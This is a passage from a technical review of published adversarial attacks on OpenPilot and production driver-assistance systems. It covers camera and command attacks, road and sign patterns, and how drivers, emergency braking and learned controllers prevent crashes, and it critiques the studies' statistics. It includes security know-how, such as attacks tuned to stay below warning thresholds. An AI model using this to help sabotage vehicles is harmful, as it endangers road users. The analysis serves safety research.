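where *c* is the closing speed in metres per second. This limits *c* to about 1.7 m/s, or 4 mph. A driver who became uneasy at 15 m could cope with 4.9 m/s, almost three times as much. At 40 mph, 15 m is less than one second of driving, so many attentive people would probably react at least that early. The published prevention rate of 17.4% may therefore say more about the chosen distance than about what drivers can do.

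The way the driver brakes also reduces the chance of success. Both this study and the group's earlier work use a curve for the braking force:

share of full braking = *e*^(10*t* − 12) / (1 + *e*^(10*t* − 12)).

The driver's braking force reaches half of its maximum at *t* = 1.2 seconds and 95% at *t* = 1.5 seconds. If *t* starts when the 2.5-second reaction time ends, the driver does not reach half force until 3.7 seconds after the first sign of danger. The limit on the closing speed then falls from 1.7 to about 1.2 m/s.

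A test with replayed video shows that the outcome of an attack depends heavily on noticing it. Researchers replaced the live camera images with a seven-second recording of an earlier drive. The recorded lane lines did not quite match the real ones, and in 72.6% of runs the car moved into the next lane without hitting anything. After the researchers chose a starting moment when the recording almost matched the live picture, 95.1% of runs ended in a collision with the lead vehicle or an object beside the road.

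In a repeat of the test, a driver who intervened 2.5 seconds after the attack began prevented every crash. This suggests that drivers can react in time if they recognise the attack when it starts. The test did not measure whether they would notice the switch, because the simulation made the driver respond whatever the screen showed. For attacks on cruise control, failing to notice may therefore be a bigger problem than reacting slowly.

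Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed driver model and thresholds may affect the results, and that real cars may have further checks that would make the attack less effective.

### Attacks on the control commands

The same group's earlier paper, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022), shows the same dependence on the driver's rules. In this study, the attacker falsified OpenPilot's commands for acceleration, braking and steering instead of changing the camera images. The tests used the same simulator, with the same four lead-vehicle behaviours and starting gaps of 50, 70 or 100 m. The simulated driver was alert, but the simulation had no AEB.

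The abstract reports that 83.4% of attacks succeeded, 99.7% of them without any warning. An attack counted as successful if it caused a hazard, such as following too closely, stopping for no reason or leaving the lane. Of 1,440 runs, 1,201 led to a hazard, 1,197 of them without an alert, and 641 (44.5%) led to a crash. Attacks that braked the car, whether or not they also steered it, caused 471 of the hazards but no crashes, although a needless stop on a busy road could lead to a rear-end collision.

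OpenPilot's forward collision warning never sounded during these attacks. The warning sounds only when the software's braking command exceeds a threshold, and the attack kept the command below it. The few alerts that occurred concerned the steering.

The researchers compared an abrupt acceleration attack with a more gradual one. The abrupt attack, a fixed command of 2.4 m/s², led to a hazard after an average of 3.3 seconds. The driver prevented the original hazard in 200 of 240 runs, but half of the runs still ended in a crash, partly because the driver's response created new dangers. For example, a car that brakes to avoid the vehicle ahead may stop in its lane and be hit from behind.

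The team then limited the acceleration to 2 m/s² and kept the speed within 10% of the cruising speed. The average time before a hazard rose to 5.0 seconds, twice the driver's reaction time. The attack still caused crashes in 160 of 240 runs, and the driver prevented only one crash. The extra time didn't help because the simulated driver responded only to acceleration above the permitted maximum or to a speed more than 10% too high, and the attack stayed within both limits. A real driver might well react to five seconds of steady acceleration towards another car, even if the acceleration stayed below the maximum.

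When an attack steered the car without braking, average times to a hazard ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, which was too short for the driver to prevent any of the hazards. Steering to the right led to a crash in every run, but the more restrained left-steering attack caused only one crash in 240 runs. The researchers attribute this difference to the car starting near the right-hand guardrail on a road that curved left. Even without an attack, their lane centering let the car touch or cross the lane lines about once every two seconds, so the steering results partly reflect weak lane keeping in the simulator.

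In their later work, Zhou and colleagues compared attacks on the commands with attacks on the camera images. They adapted the restrained acceleration attack to the new simulation, which added AEB. According to an earlier version of the paper, this attack succeeded in 99.5% of runs with AEB off and 20.3% with AEB on. They did not test the safeguards against a version of the attack that always used the maximum permitted acceleration.

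The paper concludes that attacks on camera images are better than command attacks at avoiding the safeguards. Part of the difference comes from the choice of sensor. In the command attack test, AEB used the same camera as the cruise control, but it had accurate data because the attack left the images unchanged. The command attack, which succeeded in 20.3% of runs, should therefore be compared with the optimised image attack against AEB with an independent sensor, which succeeded in 48.7%.

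The remaining difference probably comes from how quickly the car closes in. The command attack changed the car's speed more, which would make AEB respond while the gap was still wide. An attacker who controls the commands could also make smaller changes, so the image attack's advantage may come from its slow build-up rather than from targeting the camera.

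## Simulated attacks on speed and steering together

Zhou and colleagues attacked only the car's speed, so its steering kept working normally. Chen and colleagues attacked the speed, the steering, and both at once, and tried each attack against several combinations of driver, command limits and AEB. Comparing these combinations can show whether the safeguards add to one another or interfere with each other.

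### The simulated drives

Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot 0.9.7, the latest stable version at the time, in MetaDrive, which is OpenPilot's official simulator. The car travelled at 50 mph on a dry highway with straight and curved stretches, starting 60 or 230 m behind the lead vehicle. Each run lasted up to 100 seconds, twice as long as in the cruise control study. The six scenarios differ in what happens ahead of the car:

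- The lead vehicle holds 30 mph.
- The lead vehicle speeds up from 30 to 40 mph.
- The lead vehicle slows from 40 to 30 mph.
- The lead vehicle travels at 30 mph and then brakes suddenly to a stop.
- The lead vehicle holds 30 mph, and another vehicle cuts in from the neighbouring lane.
- Two vehicles travel ahead at 30 mph, and the nearer one moves into the next lane.

The distance attack adds errors of 10 to 38 m to the estimated gap, as in the earlier timing examples. The curvature attack changes the car's target curvature by 3% when the car drives over a patch on the road. Chen and colleagues equate this with a steering change of up to 10 degrees. The mixed attack does both. Six scenarios, two starting distances and ten repeats give 120 runs for each attack, so the three attacks give 360 runs for each combination of safeguards.

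The simulated driver brakes for the same signs as in the cruise control study, except for the disturbance on the screen, and also brakes when another vehicle cuts in. If the lane departure warning sounds or the car comes within 0.5 m of a lane line, the driver steers back to the middle of the lane after the usual 2.5-second delay.

### How OpenPilot drove without an attack

Even without an attack, 12 of 120 runs ended in an accident. Ten of these happened in the sudden-stop scenario, when the lead vehicle braked on a curve and OpenPilot was still approaching too fast. Since that scenario had 20 runs, it may be that every run from one starting distance crashed and none from the other did. In that case, the ten repeats at each distance would add little information.

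OpenPilot also kept to its lane poorly. In the scenario with the slowing lead vehicle, the car came within 7 cm of a lane line. In four of the six scenarios, it came within 0.5 m of one, the distance that triggers the simulated driver to steer back. The driver may therefore have begun to respond in some runs before the attack moved the car, which would overstate how well the driver stops steering attacks.

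With an attack and no safeguards, all 360 runs ended in an accident, though some presumably would have anyway. The distance attack caused a forward collision in 82.5% of runs. In the other 17.5%, the car left its lane because it took a curve too fast or swerved to avoid a vehicle that had cut in. The mixed attack mostly made the car leave its lane, since the steering error takes effect sooner. Chen and colleagues also found that the network stopped detecting the lead vehicle at a gap of about 2 m, and the car then accelerated into it.

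### What each combination prevented

The table lists the prevention rate for each combination of safeguards. The last row is for a learned controller that takes over when it detects an attack.

| Safeguards | Distance attack | Curvature attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Shared-sensor AEB alone | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
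| Independent-sensor AEB alone | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and shared-sensor AEB | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, command limits and independent-sensor AEB | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Learned controller alone | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

With 120 runs, a rate near 50% has a sampling error of about ±9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has an error of about ±13 points. Both errors are larger if the ten repeats of a situation tend to have the same outcome. Many differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret, including the effect of the command limits on the first two attacks.

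The curvature attack shows this noise directly. It leaves the estimated gap correct, so both kinds of AEB work with correct data and should do equally well. On their own, they prevented 48 and 49 accidents out of 120. Together with the driver and the command limits, they prevented 47.3% and 53.3%. The 47.3% matches 52 of 110 runs, so ten runs are probably missing from it.

Against the distance attack, independent-sensor AEB prevented every accident without help from the driver, including in the sudden-stop scenario, where OpenPilot crashed in half of the attack-free runs. Shared-sensor AEB prevented only 23 of 120 accidents. Lane departures fell from 21 to zero, but forward collisions fell only from 99 to 97. The small drop in forward collisions fits the earlier calculation for a slow approach.

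The driver alone braked in about two thirds of the distance attacks but prevented only 40% of the accidents. So in at least a quarter of the runs, the driver braked and the car still crashed or left its lane.

### How braking can keep a car in its lane

AEB does not steer, yet it prevented about 40% of the accidents from the curvature attack, all of which were lane departures. A constant error in the curvature moves the car sideways by

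sideways offset = ½ × error in curvature × *s*²,

where *s* is the distance that the car has driven since the error began. The offset depends on distance and not on time, so a car that stops early enough never reaches the line.

If the error is 0.001 per metre and the car has 0.9 m to spare on each side, it reaches the lane line after 42 m, or 1.9 seconds at 50 mph. Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops the car from that speed in 31 m, so AEB can keep it in its lane only by starting to brake within the first 11 m, or half a second.

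AEB brakes for the vehicle ahead and does not monitor the lane, so it starts this early only by luck. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was accelerating towards the lead vehicle, which triggered AEB before the car had left its lane. In the curvature attack the gap data were correct, so this acceleration presumably came from OpenPilot's ordinary driving. Even without an attack, the software approached other vehicles fast and braked late, and in three of the six scenarios the time to collision (TTC) fell below the warning threshold.

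When AEB braked, it nearly always prevented an accident. In the curvature attack, shared-sensor AEB braked in 49 runs and prevented 48 accidents. In the mixed attack, independent-sensor AEB braked in 52 runs and prevented 50. In the other runs that ended in accidents, nothing ahead was close enough to trigger AEB. AEB would also not help a car alone on the road, but all six scenarios have a vehicle in front. None has a vehicle behind, so the simulation could not count collisions from behind.

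### Reaction time and road grip

Chen and colleagues repeated the tests of the driver alone with six reaction times.

| Reaction time | Distance attack | Curvature attack | Mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.3% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| 1.5 s | 55.0% | 55.8% | 70.0% |
| 2.0 s | 55.0% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| 2.5 s | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| 3.0 s | 43.3% | 52.5% | 60.8% |
| 3.5 s | 41.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

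A fast reaction helped most against the curvature attack, where a driver who reacted in 1.0 second prevented almost twice as many accidents as one who took 3.5 seconds. Against the distance attack, even the fastest driver failed in nearly half of the runs. As in the cruise control study, those failures probably come from the rules that determine when the simulated driver reacts.

In the curvature attack, a driver who needed 2.5 seconds to react prevented almost half of the lane departures. This is surprising because, in the road-pattern tests by Sato and colleagues, such a driver would have been far too late to keep the car in its lane. The simulated steering error may have been milder than the one the road pattern produced. OpenPilot's tendency to drift towards the line may also have led the driver to react sooner.

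Road friction had little effect on prevention rates until it was very low. With the driver, the command limits and shared-sensor AEB all active, halving the friction changed the rates by no more than a few percentage points. At a quarter of the normal friction, roughly that of an icy road, the rate fell from 50.8% to 43.3% for the distance attack and from 47.3% to 18.3% for the curvature attack.

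The difference makes sense if cutting grip to a quarter reduces the strongest braking from 8 to 2 m/s². A car closing on another at 5 m/s then needs about 6 m to match its speed instead of 1.6 m, and it often has that much room. A car that must stop from 50 mph before it leaves its lane needs 125 m instead of 31 m. Steering back into the lane also needs grip. Chen and colleagues did not test poor light, because changing the lighting in the simulator made OpenPilot drive badly even without an attack.

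### Whether AEB got in the driver's way

In the mixed attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver together with the command limits and AEB prevented only 50.0 to 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to AEB's priority over the driver. Most accidents in this attack were lane departures, which the driver can prevent by steering, but the driver's steering would have no effect while AEB is braking.

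Their own figures do not support this explanation. The driver alone prevented accidents in 83 of 120 runs, and adding the command limits, without AEB, reduced this to 46 (38.3%). Adding AEB then raised it to 60 with the shared sensor and 62 with the independent one.

The small number of times AEB braked is also evidence against this explanation. When the driver was combined with shared-sensor AEB, AEB braked in only 15 of the 120 runs. Even if it had stopped the driver from preventing an accident each time, that would account for at most 15 of the 23 accidents that the driver alone would have prevented.

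It is harder to say why the command limits had this effect. Part of the reason may be that they removed a sign of danger. In the group's 2022 study, the simulated driver noticed an acceleration only when it exceeded the permitted maximum. If the same rule applied here, a car with command limits would never accelerate hard enough to alarm the driver. With the limits on, the driver braked in 59% of the mixed attacks instead of 64%, and in 52% of the distance attacks instead of 66%. But prevention in the distance attack did not fall, so the missing sign cannot fully explain the effect. The limits may also have weakened the driver's own braking, but that cannot fully explain it either, for the same reason.

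The low figure of 38.3% could also be due to chance, since it comes from a single series of runs. The 69.2% for the driver alone looks reliable, because reaction times of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds gave nearly the same rate. The difference of 31 points is far outside the sampling error for independent runs. But if the ten repeats of each combination of scenario and starting distance usually ended the same way, the difference would reflect only about four of the 12 combinations. Chen and colleagues did not test the driver and AEB without the command limits, which would have separated the two effects.

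There is still some evidence that AEB intervened in place of the driver. With independent-sensor AEB added to the driver and the command limits, the share of runs in which the driver steered fell from 41% to 14% in the curvature attack and from 33% to 13% in the mixed attack. Some of the lost steering corrections might have kept the car in its lane, but in other runs AEB may have stopped the car before the driver needed to steer. Prevention rose slightly in the curvature attack and by 13 percentage points in the mixed attack, so AEB's benefits in other runs more than offset any successful corrections it prevented.

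Any such conflict also depends on the arbitration rule. Chen and colleagues cite a company blog post and a university news article for their order of priority. UN Regulation 152, which they cite as a guideline for their AEB, has a different rule. According to its introduction, the driver can take over from emergency braking at any time through a conscious action such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. Under that rule, a driver would override AEB by steering either back towards the lane or the wrong way.

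### How often the safeguards fail together

Two safeguards that fail in different situations are worth more than two that fail in the same ones. If the failures of the driver and AEB were statistically independent, the combined prevention rate would be

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

where *p* is the rate for the driver with command limits and *q* the rate for AEB alone. The predictions in the next table come from a separate calculation with the published rates. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison.

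| Attack | Type of AEB | Driver and command limits | AEB alone | Predicted together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Independent sensor | 45.8% | 40.8% | 68.0% | 53.3% |
| Mixed | Independent sensor | 38.3% | 41.7% | 64.0% | 51.7% |
| Distance | Shared sensor | 45.0% | 19.2% | 55.5% | 50.8% |
| Curvature | Shared sensor | 45.8% | 40.0% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| Mixed | Shared sensor | 38.3% | 25.8% | 54.3% | 50.0% |

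All five measured rates are below the prediction. For the distance attack and the mixed attack with a shared sensor, the difference is within sampling error. For the other three, it is 12 to 20 points, which is more than chance would usually produce if the runs were independent.

The second safeguard therefore adds little. In the curvature attack, the driver and the command limits failed in 54.2% of runs, and adding independent-sensor AEB reduced this by 7.5 percentage points. If AEB caused no failures in runs that the driver would have handled safely, it prevented about one in seven of the failures that occurred without it, whereas on its own it prevented two in five accidents.

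The likely reason is that some scenarios are hard for both safeguards. Suppose half of the scenarios are easy and half are hard, and each safeguard prevents 80% of accidents in the easy half and 10% in the hard half. Each then prevents 45% on average, so the formula predicts that the two together would prevent 70%. They would actually prevent 96% in the easy half and 19% in the hard half, or 57.5% overall. The result is lower than predicted even though the safeguards don't interfere with each other and fail independently within each half.

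In the curvature attack, a situation might be hard when the car leaves its lane quickly while the lead vehicle is still far away. The driver has too little time to steer, and AEB has no reason to brake, even with accurate readings from its separate sensor. Interference between AEB and the driver could also lower the combined rate. Only the results for each scenario would show how much each cause contributes.

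The same caution applies to calculations for real cars. Multiplying the failure rates of a driver, a warning and a braking system gives a very small chance that all three fail, but this estimate is valid only if their failures are unrelated. A wet bend or a sudden stop ahead can make all three fail at once.

### A learned controller as a safeguard

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a second neural network could take over from OpenPilot during an attack. Earlier work had used similar methods to help drones recover from false sensor data. The network predicts normal throttle and steering from the past 0.2 seconds of data on the car's speed, the gap to the lead vehicle, the positions of the lane lines, and the throttle and steering commands. It learned to do this from drives without an attack. During the attacks, it received correct data from a separate source.

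To decide when to intervene, the system compares the network's commands with OpenPilot's and adds up the differences:

*S*(next) = max(0, *S* + *δ* − *b*),

where *δ* is the present difference between the two commands and *b* is a small allowance for normal disagreement. The network takes over when *S* exceeds a threshold and returns control when the difference falls below *b*. If *b* is 0.1 and the threshold is 1, a steady difference of 0.3 leads to a takeover after six control cycles, or 0.06 seconds. A difference of 0.05 never does.

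Against the distance attack, this controller reduced the number of forward collisions from 99 to 2. But the car left its lane in 79 runs, compared with 21 when it had no safeguards. The overall prevention rate was therefore only 32.5%. Against the mixed attack, the rate was 23.1%, the lowest of any safeguard tested.

The controller had correct data during these lane departures, so deceived sensors cannot explain them, but its training might. If it learned from OpenPilot's own driving, it would have copied software that came within centimetres of the lane line in ordinary use. Its training data would also have included few recoveries from dangerous positions, because these are rare in drives without an attack. Chen and colleagues present the network as a basic baseline and expect a more advanced model to do better.

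Independent-sensor AEB also had correct data, and it used a few fixed thresholds to prevent every accident in the distance attack. It could brake but not steer, so it had fewer ways to cause a new accident. The two did equally well against the curvature attack, where braking doesn't help much.

### Why independent-sensor AEB did so much better than in the cruise control study

In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, a driver, command limits and independent-sensor AEB together prevented 51.3% of the collisions from the optimised attack. AEB alone prevented all collisions in the tests by Chen and colleagues. They do not discuss this difference in results, although the two research teams overlap and their AEB designs follow the same stages.

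The attacks themselves probably account for much of the difference, because AEB brakes earlier when the approach is more abrupt. Zhou and colleagues designed their attack to avoid sudden changes in the estimated gap. Chen and colleagues added fixed errors to the network's output. When the true gap falls below 20 m, their error jumps from 15 to 38 m, so the estimated gap jumps from 35 to 58 m from one camera image to the next. Zhou and colleagues also tried attacking the network's output, and found that this changed the speed and acceleration more visibly than their attack on the images.

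Another of their tests supports this explanation. They recorded the acceleration commands produced by the image attack and replayed them in new runs with unaltered camera images. AEB then had correct data from the ordinary camera, but 34.5% of the runs still ended in a collision. So the gradual motion seems to cause collisions even when nobody has tampered with the images.

However, the gradual motion cannot explain the crashes by itself. Measurement errors may also have contributed to the crashes in the cruise control study. Chen and colleagues describe their independent source only as secure. If it supplied exact positions from the simulator, AEB would have had no measurement errors. Zhou and colleagues had also checked their AEB only in approaches with a speed difference of at least 10 km/h, so they could have missed a weakness in very slow approaches.

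The difference in speed probably matters less. The car approached at 60 mph in one study and 50 mph in the other, but the lead vehicle was also faster in the first, and the AEB thresholds rise with the car's speed. The software may matter more, because OpenPilot 0.9.7 keeps a larger distance than version 0.8.9, about 24 to 30 m in the runs without an attack, which leaves AEB more room. The simulators also differ, and how each models braking could affect the last few metres.

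Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so how much each one contributes is unknown. Running the gradual attack in the newer simulation, first with exact data for AEB and then with realistic sensor errors, would separate the two most likely causes. Comma.ai's post on *openpilot 0.9.9* describes a later driving model, which may keep a different distance again. The 100% figure applies to abrupt errors and a sensor that may have been perfect, while the 51.3% figure applies to a slow drift and an imperfect sensor.

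## Tests on real vehicles and commercial systems

In a simulation, the researchers decide how AEB works, and the results depend heavily on those decisions. A real car has the manufacturer's own warning and braking systems, including their sensors and thresholds. Only a few teams have tested attacks on such cars, and all of their tests were at low speed. The most detailed one concerns steering.

### The Toyota Camry test

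Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry. OpenPilot handled steering, cruise control and lane departure warning, while the car's factory systems provided forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. They drove on a rarely used dead-end road at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot engages on this car. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane to represent a road barrier or an oncoming vehicle.

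Sato and colleagues injected the effect of their road pattern at the output of OpenPilot's lane detection, without placing the pattern on the road. The effect came from a simulation at the same speed. The car hit boxes in all ten attacked runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. It never touched them in ten runs without the attack.

The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane lines as the steering. The cruise control did not slow the car because it detected no vehicle ahead. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never activated.

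The injected data did not affect the factory sensors, so this was a real-world test of AEB with independent sensors. AEB prevented none of the ten collisions. The lane ahead of the Camry was empty, whereas in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, AEB prevented about 41% of the steering-attack accidents because it happened to brake for a vehicle ahead.

Because the team injected the attack, the test does not show that a printed pattern would deceive a moving car. They tested a printed pattern separately, on a 1:12 scale paper road with OpenPilot's own camera device on a tripod. The pattern produced a steering command of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° they had designed it for. Without the pattern, the command was 0.9° to the right. Under 12 lighting conditions, the command with the pattern stayed between 20° and 24° to the left. The team had no private test track on which to try a printed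 pattern on a moving car.

### Whether cardboard boxes are a fair target

Cardboard reflects radar much more weakly than the metal of a car, and AEB designers have good reason not to brake hard for every light object near the road. The concrete barrier or truck from the team's simulations might have triggered the brakes. In their follow-up paper, the researchers point out that vehicle tests use similar but larger objects, and that an attacker could put heavy weights in the boxes. A weighted box can damage a car, but that doesn't mean AEB should be able to recognise it.

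The five warnings suggest that the Camry detected the boxes at least some of the time. The researchers suspect that AEB failed because Toyota set it to brake only when a collision is extremely likely, as the owner's manual indicates. They also cite a 60% failure rate for AEB on popular cars, but the cited article is about pedestrians. Driving the Camry straight at the boxes without OpenPilot would have shown whether its AEB brakes for cardboard.

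The position of the boxes probably mattered as much as the material. The boxes were not in the car's path until it began to swerve, and a system that braked for everything beside the lane would brake for parked cars and signposts. At 28 mph, a hard stop at 8 m/s² takes about 10 m, so AEB has to brake at least 0.8 seconds before the impact. In the team's tests on recorded drives, the car took an average of 0.89 seconds to reach the lane line. If the Camry swerved as quickly, AEB had about a tenth of a second to identify the danger.

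Even if AEB had braked fully at the moment of the average warning, the car would have had less than 6 m left and would still have hit the boxes, though less severely, at about 18 mph. A metal obstacle in the same place might have triggered the brakes sooner, but the car would not have had much more time to brake.

Chen (2023), senior author on the Camry study, summarises the test on a slide in *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems* as a "100% (10/10) crash rate for real vehicle w/ AEB". The slide doesn't mention the cardboard boxes or their position beside the lane, so a reader might take the figure as a general result about AEB.

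### What ten runs can show

Ten runs with the attack and ten without are enough to show that the attack caused the collisions. If the attack had no effect and ten of the 20 runs ended in a collision by chance, the probability that these would be exactly the ten attacked runs would be 1 in 184,756.

Ten runs are too few to show precisely how often the safeguards fail. If the true collision rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of ten collisions in ten runs is *p*¹⁰. This is at least 5% for any *p* above about 0.74, so automatic emergency braking might still prevent up to about a quarter of such collisions. Five forward collision warnings in ten runs are compatible with a true warning rate anywhere between 19% and 81%.

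These ranges also apply only to the car, road, speed and boxes tested. More runs would narrow the ranges, but would not show how another manufacturer's AEB behaves, or how the Camry's would respond to an oncoming truck.

### Attacks on cruise control

A vehicle straight ahead is a fairer test of AEB because it is in the car's path from the start. In *An Adversarial Attack on DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2021), Guo, Dipalma and colleagues put a pattern on the back of a truck in the CARLA simulator and let OpenPilot follow it. They did not model a driver, FCW or AEB.

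The attack only works at short range, so the truck has to slow down first. When both vehicles travel at the same speed *v*, in metres per second, this version of OpenPilot aims for a gap of

safe gap = 1.8 × *v* + 4 metres.

The gap between the car and the truck is 36 m at 40 mph and shrinks to 20 m only when both vehicles have slowed to about 20 mph. Guo and colleagues designed the pattern to work within 20 m. In their example, the truck begins to slow from 40 mph, and the pattern takes effect 12 seconds later, at a gap of 22.5 m. The car starts to accelerate 2.5 seconds after that and hits the truck 7.1 seconds later.

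For about two of those 7.1 seconds, the network detected the truck again and the car began to slow down. But the network's estimate of the gap was still far too large, so the car did not brake hard. Radar did not prevent the crash either. It measures distance and speed well but cannot identify an object as a vehicle, so OpenPilot uses the camera for that. If the network's confidence that a vehicle is ahead falls below 0.5, the software ignores the detection even when the radar has registered an object.

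A driver who took 2.5 seconds to react to the acceleration would still have had 4.6 seconds before the crash. The simulation shows that the pattern can deceive the cruise control long enough to cause a collision, but it does not test whether a driver or AEB would have prevented it. The abstract of the later version, *Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Guo, Sato and colleagues, 2023), refers to "state-of-the-art ACC products" but does not name a production car or mention any safeguard responding.

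Zhou and colleagues tested their attack on a real car, a 2020 Lexus NX with OpenPilot. The Lexus approached a model of a car from 50 m away with its cruise control set to 28 mph. Without the attack, it detected the model and followed it at a safe distance at about 5 mph. With the attack, which altered the image data inside the OpenPilot device, it kept going and hit the model.

In that team's real-car measurements, the warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, at least three times as early as the average warning in the Camry test. Even at the full 28 mph, a warning 1.5 seconds before impact leaves 19 m, almost twice the distance a hard stop requires. AEB that braked at the warning could therefore have prevented the collision. The test examined the network's output and the cruise control, so it provides little evidence of whether factory AEB would have braked in time.

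A pattern on the vehicle ahead can also affect steering. In *Remote Adversarial Attack on Automated Lane Centering*, Cao, Guo and colleagues used a pattern on the back of a van to make OpenPilot leave its lane in the CARLA simulator. The demonstration did not include a real vehicle. If the attack works on the road, an attacker would not need access to the road surface.

### From a deceived detector to a traffic violation

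The OpenPilot studies count an attack as successful only if the car moves dangerously. Many other papers count the images in which a network fails to detect an object, which can be a poor predictor of what the car does. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference between missed detections and the car's behavior for patterns that hide a stop sign.

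Researchers printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often four networks detected each sign, and reproduced these detection rates in a simulator with a complete driving system. Across five pairings of an attack with a network, the network missed the sign in about 45% of images on average, and in 71.2% in the most successful pairing. Yet the simulated car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph).

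The driving system did not need to detect the sign in every image. Once an object is detected, a tracker keeps a record of it for a short time and estimates where it should be in the next image. The car only has to register the sign before reaching its braking distance, which is about 15 m at 30 mph. In one pairing, the network still detected the sign in 90.4% of images between 15 and 20 m, so the car registered it in time. Most of the misses came at longer distances and did no harm.

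The pattern also had less effect than the 71.2% figure suggests. That figure is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and in five of them, all beyond 20 m, this network did not detect an unaltered sign either. The published detection rates give an average miss rate of 66.4% for an unaltered sign, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

The simulation may also have been too favourable to the car. The researchers dropped detections at random, so the network had a new chance to detect the sign in each image. At 30 mph and 20 images a second, a car takes about seven images to get from 20 to 15 m. If each image has an independent 60% chance of a miss, the network misses all seven only 2.8% of the time. In real driving, successive images show the sign from nearly the same angle and in nearly the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next.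 Long runs of misses would then be more common than in the simulation.

An attacker can also design the pattern for the whole driving system. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the braking distance and the apparent size of the sign, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. Sato and colleagues found a similar difference for steering when their attack allowed for how the car would move. On the largest area of road they tried, it succeeded in every case, while a pattern computed for single images succeeded in half. On the smallest area, the rates were 66% and 0%.

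The share of attacks that end in a crash is the product of three probabilities:

crash rate = *P*(network deceived) × *P*(dangerous motion, if deceived) × *P*(safeguards fail, if dangerous motion).

Tests on images measure only the first factor, so they overstate how often a driver or AEB has to step in. For the older stop-sign attacks, the second factor was zero in the simulation. It may be much higher for cruise control and lane centering. A car needs to detect a stop sign only once, but it needs a correct estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead the whole time it is following. In the truck simulation, detecting the vehicle ahead again for two seconds did not prevent the crash because the distance estimate was still wrong.

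### Traffic signs on production cars

Manufacturers do not publish their perception networks, so an attacker has to compute a pattern for a different network and hope it also works on the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs. Later tests on production cars each covered only one car model.

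Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that hide stop signs or 25 mph speed limit signs. Each attack had two versions, computed for different research networks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

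Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked against the car, and both worked in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on networks that the attacks were not computed for.

| Attack | Success on other networks in the original paper | Share of images with the sign hidden, six research networks | Estimated success if the car remembers signs | Combinations that deceived a production car |
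|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars store the locations of signs they detect. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because the car can store the sign's location after detecting it for one second.

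If the attack has the same chance *f* of hiding the sign in each stretch of the approach, its overall success rate is

success rate = *f* ^*m*, where *m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*).

Here *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time the car needs to memorise the sign. If *d* is 30 m, *t* is half a second and the attack has an 80% chance of hiding the sign in each stretch, it succeeds in 37% of approaches at 30 mph.

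At 5 mph, the same formula gives 0.25%, because the car has six times as long to detect the sign. The low test speed may therefore have made the production cars look harder to fool than they would be on a street. The table's estimates are close to the results on the production cars, but the similarity is less meaningful because the estimates assume 25 to 35 mph.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. None of the six versions of the attacks worked on the one car without memory, and the only car they deceived had it. For the car without memory, the likelier explanation is that the patterns did not work on an unfamiliar network. Attackers can inspect OpenPilot's public code, so results on OpenPilot probably overstate the danger to cars whose software they cannot inspect.

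Secrecy does not guarantee protection, though. One of the two successful patterns was a version of RP2, which worked on other networks less than 20% of the time in its original paper. In every run with that pattern, the deceived car failed to show the stop sign, but it recognised altered speed limit signs from all three attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned detection differently for different signs.

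Memory also makes it easier to deceive a car with a nonexistent sign, because one brief false detection can be enough. SIB's estimated success rate on unfamiliar networks was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making one appear. The tests on production cars covered only hidden signs, so the 6.7% figure does not apply to nonexistent signs.

The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. They list a fifth model to keep the four anonymous, as agreed with the manufacturers. The true share could be much smaller if a brand uses different systems in different models.

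A stop sign missing from the display also need not lead to a crash. A driver who sees the real sign can still stop, and FCW and AEB do not depend on sign recognition.

### Speed, surprise and repetition

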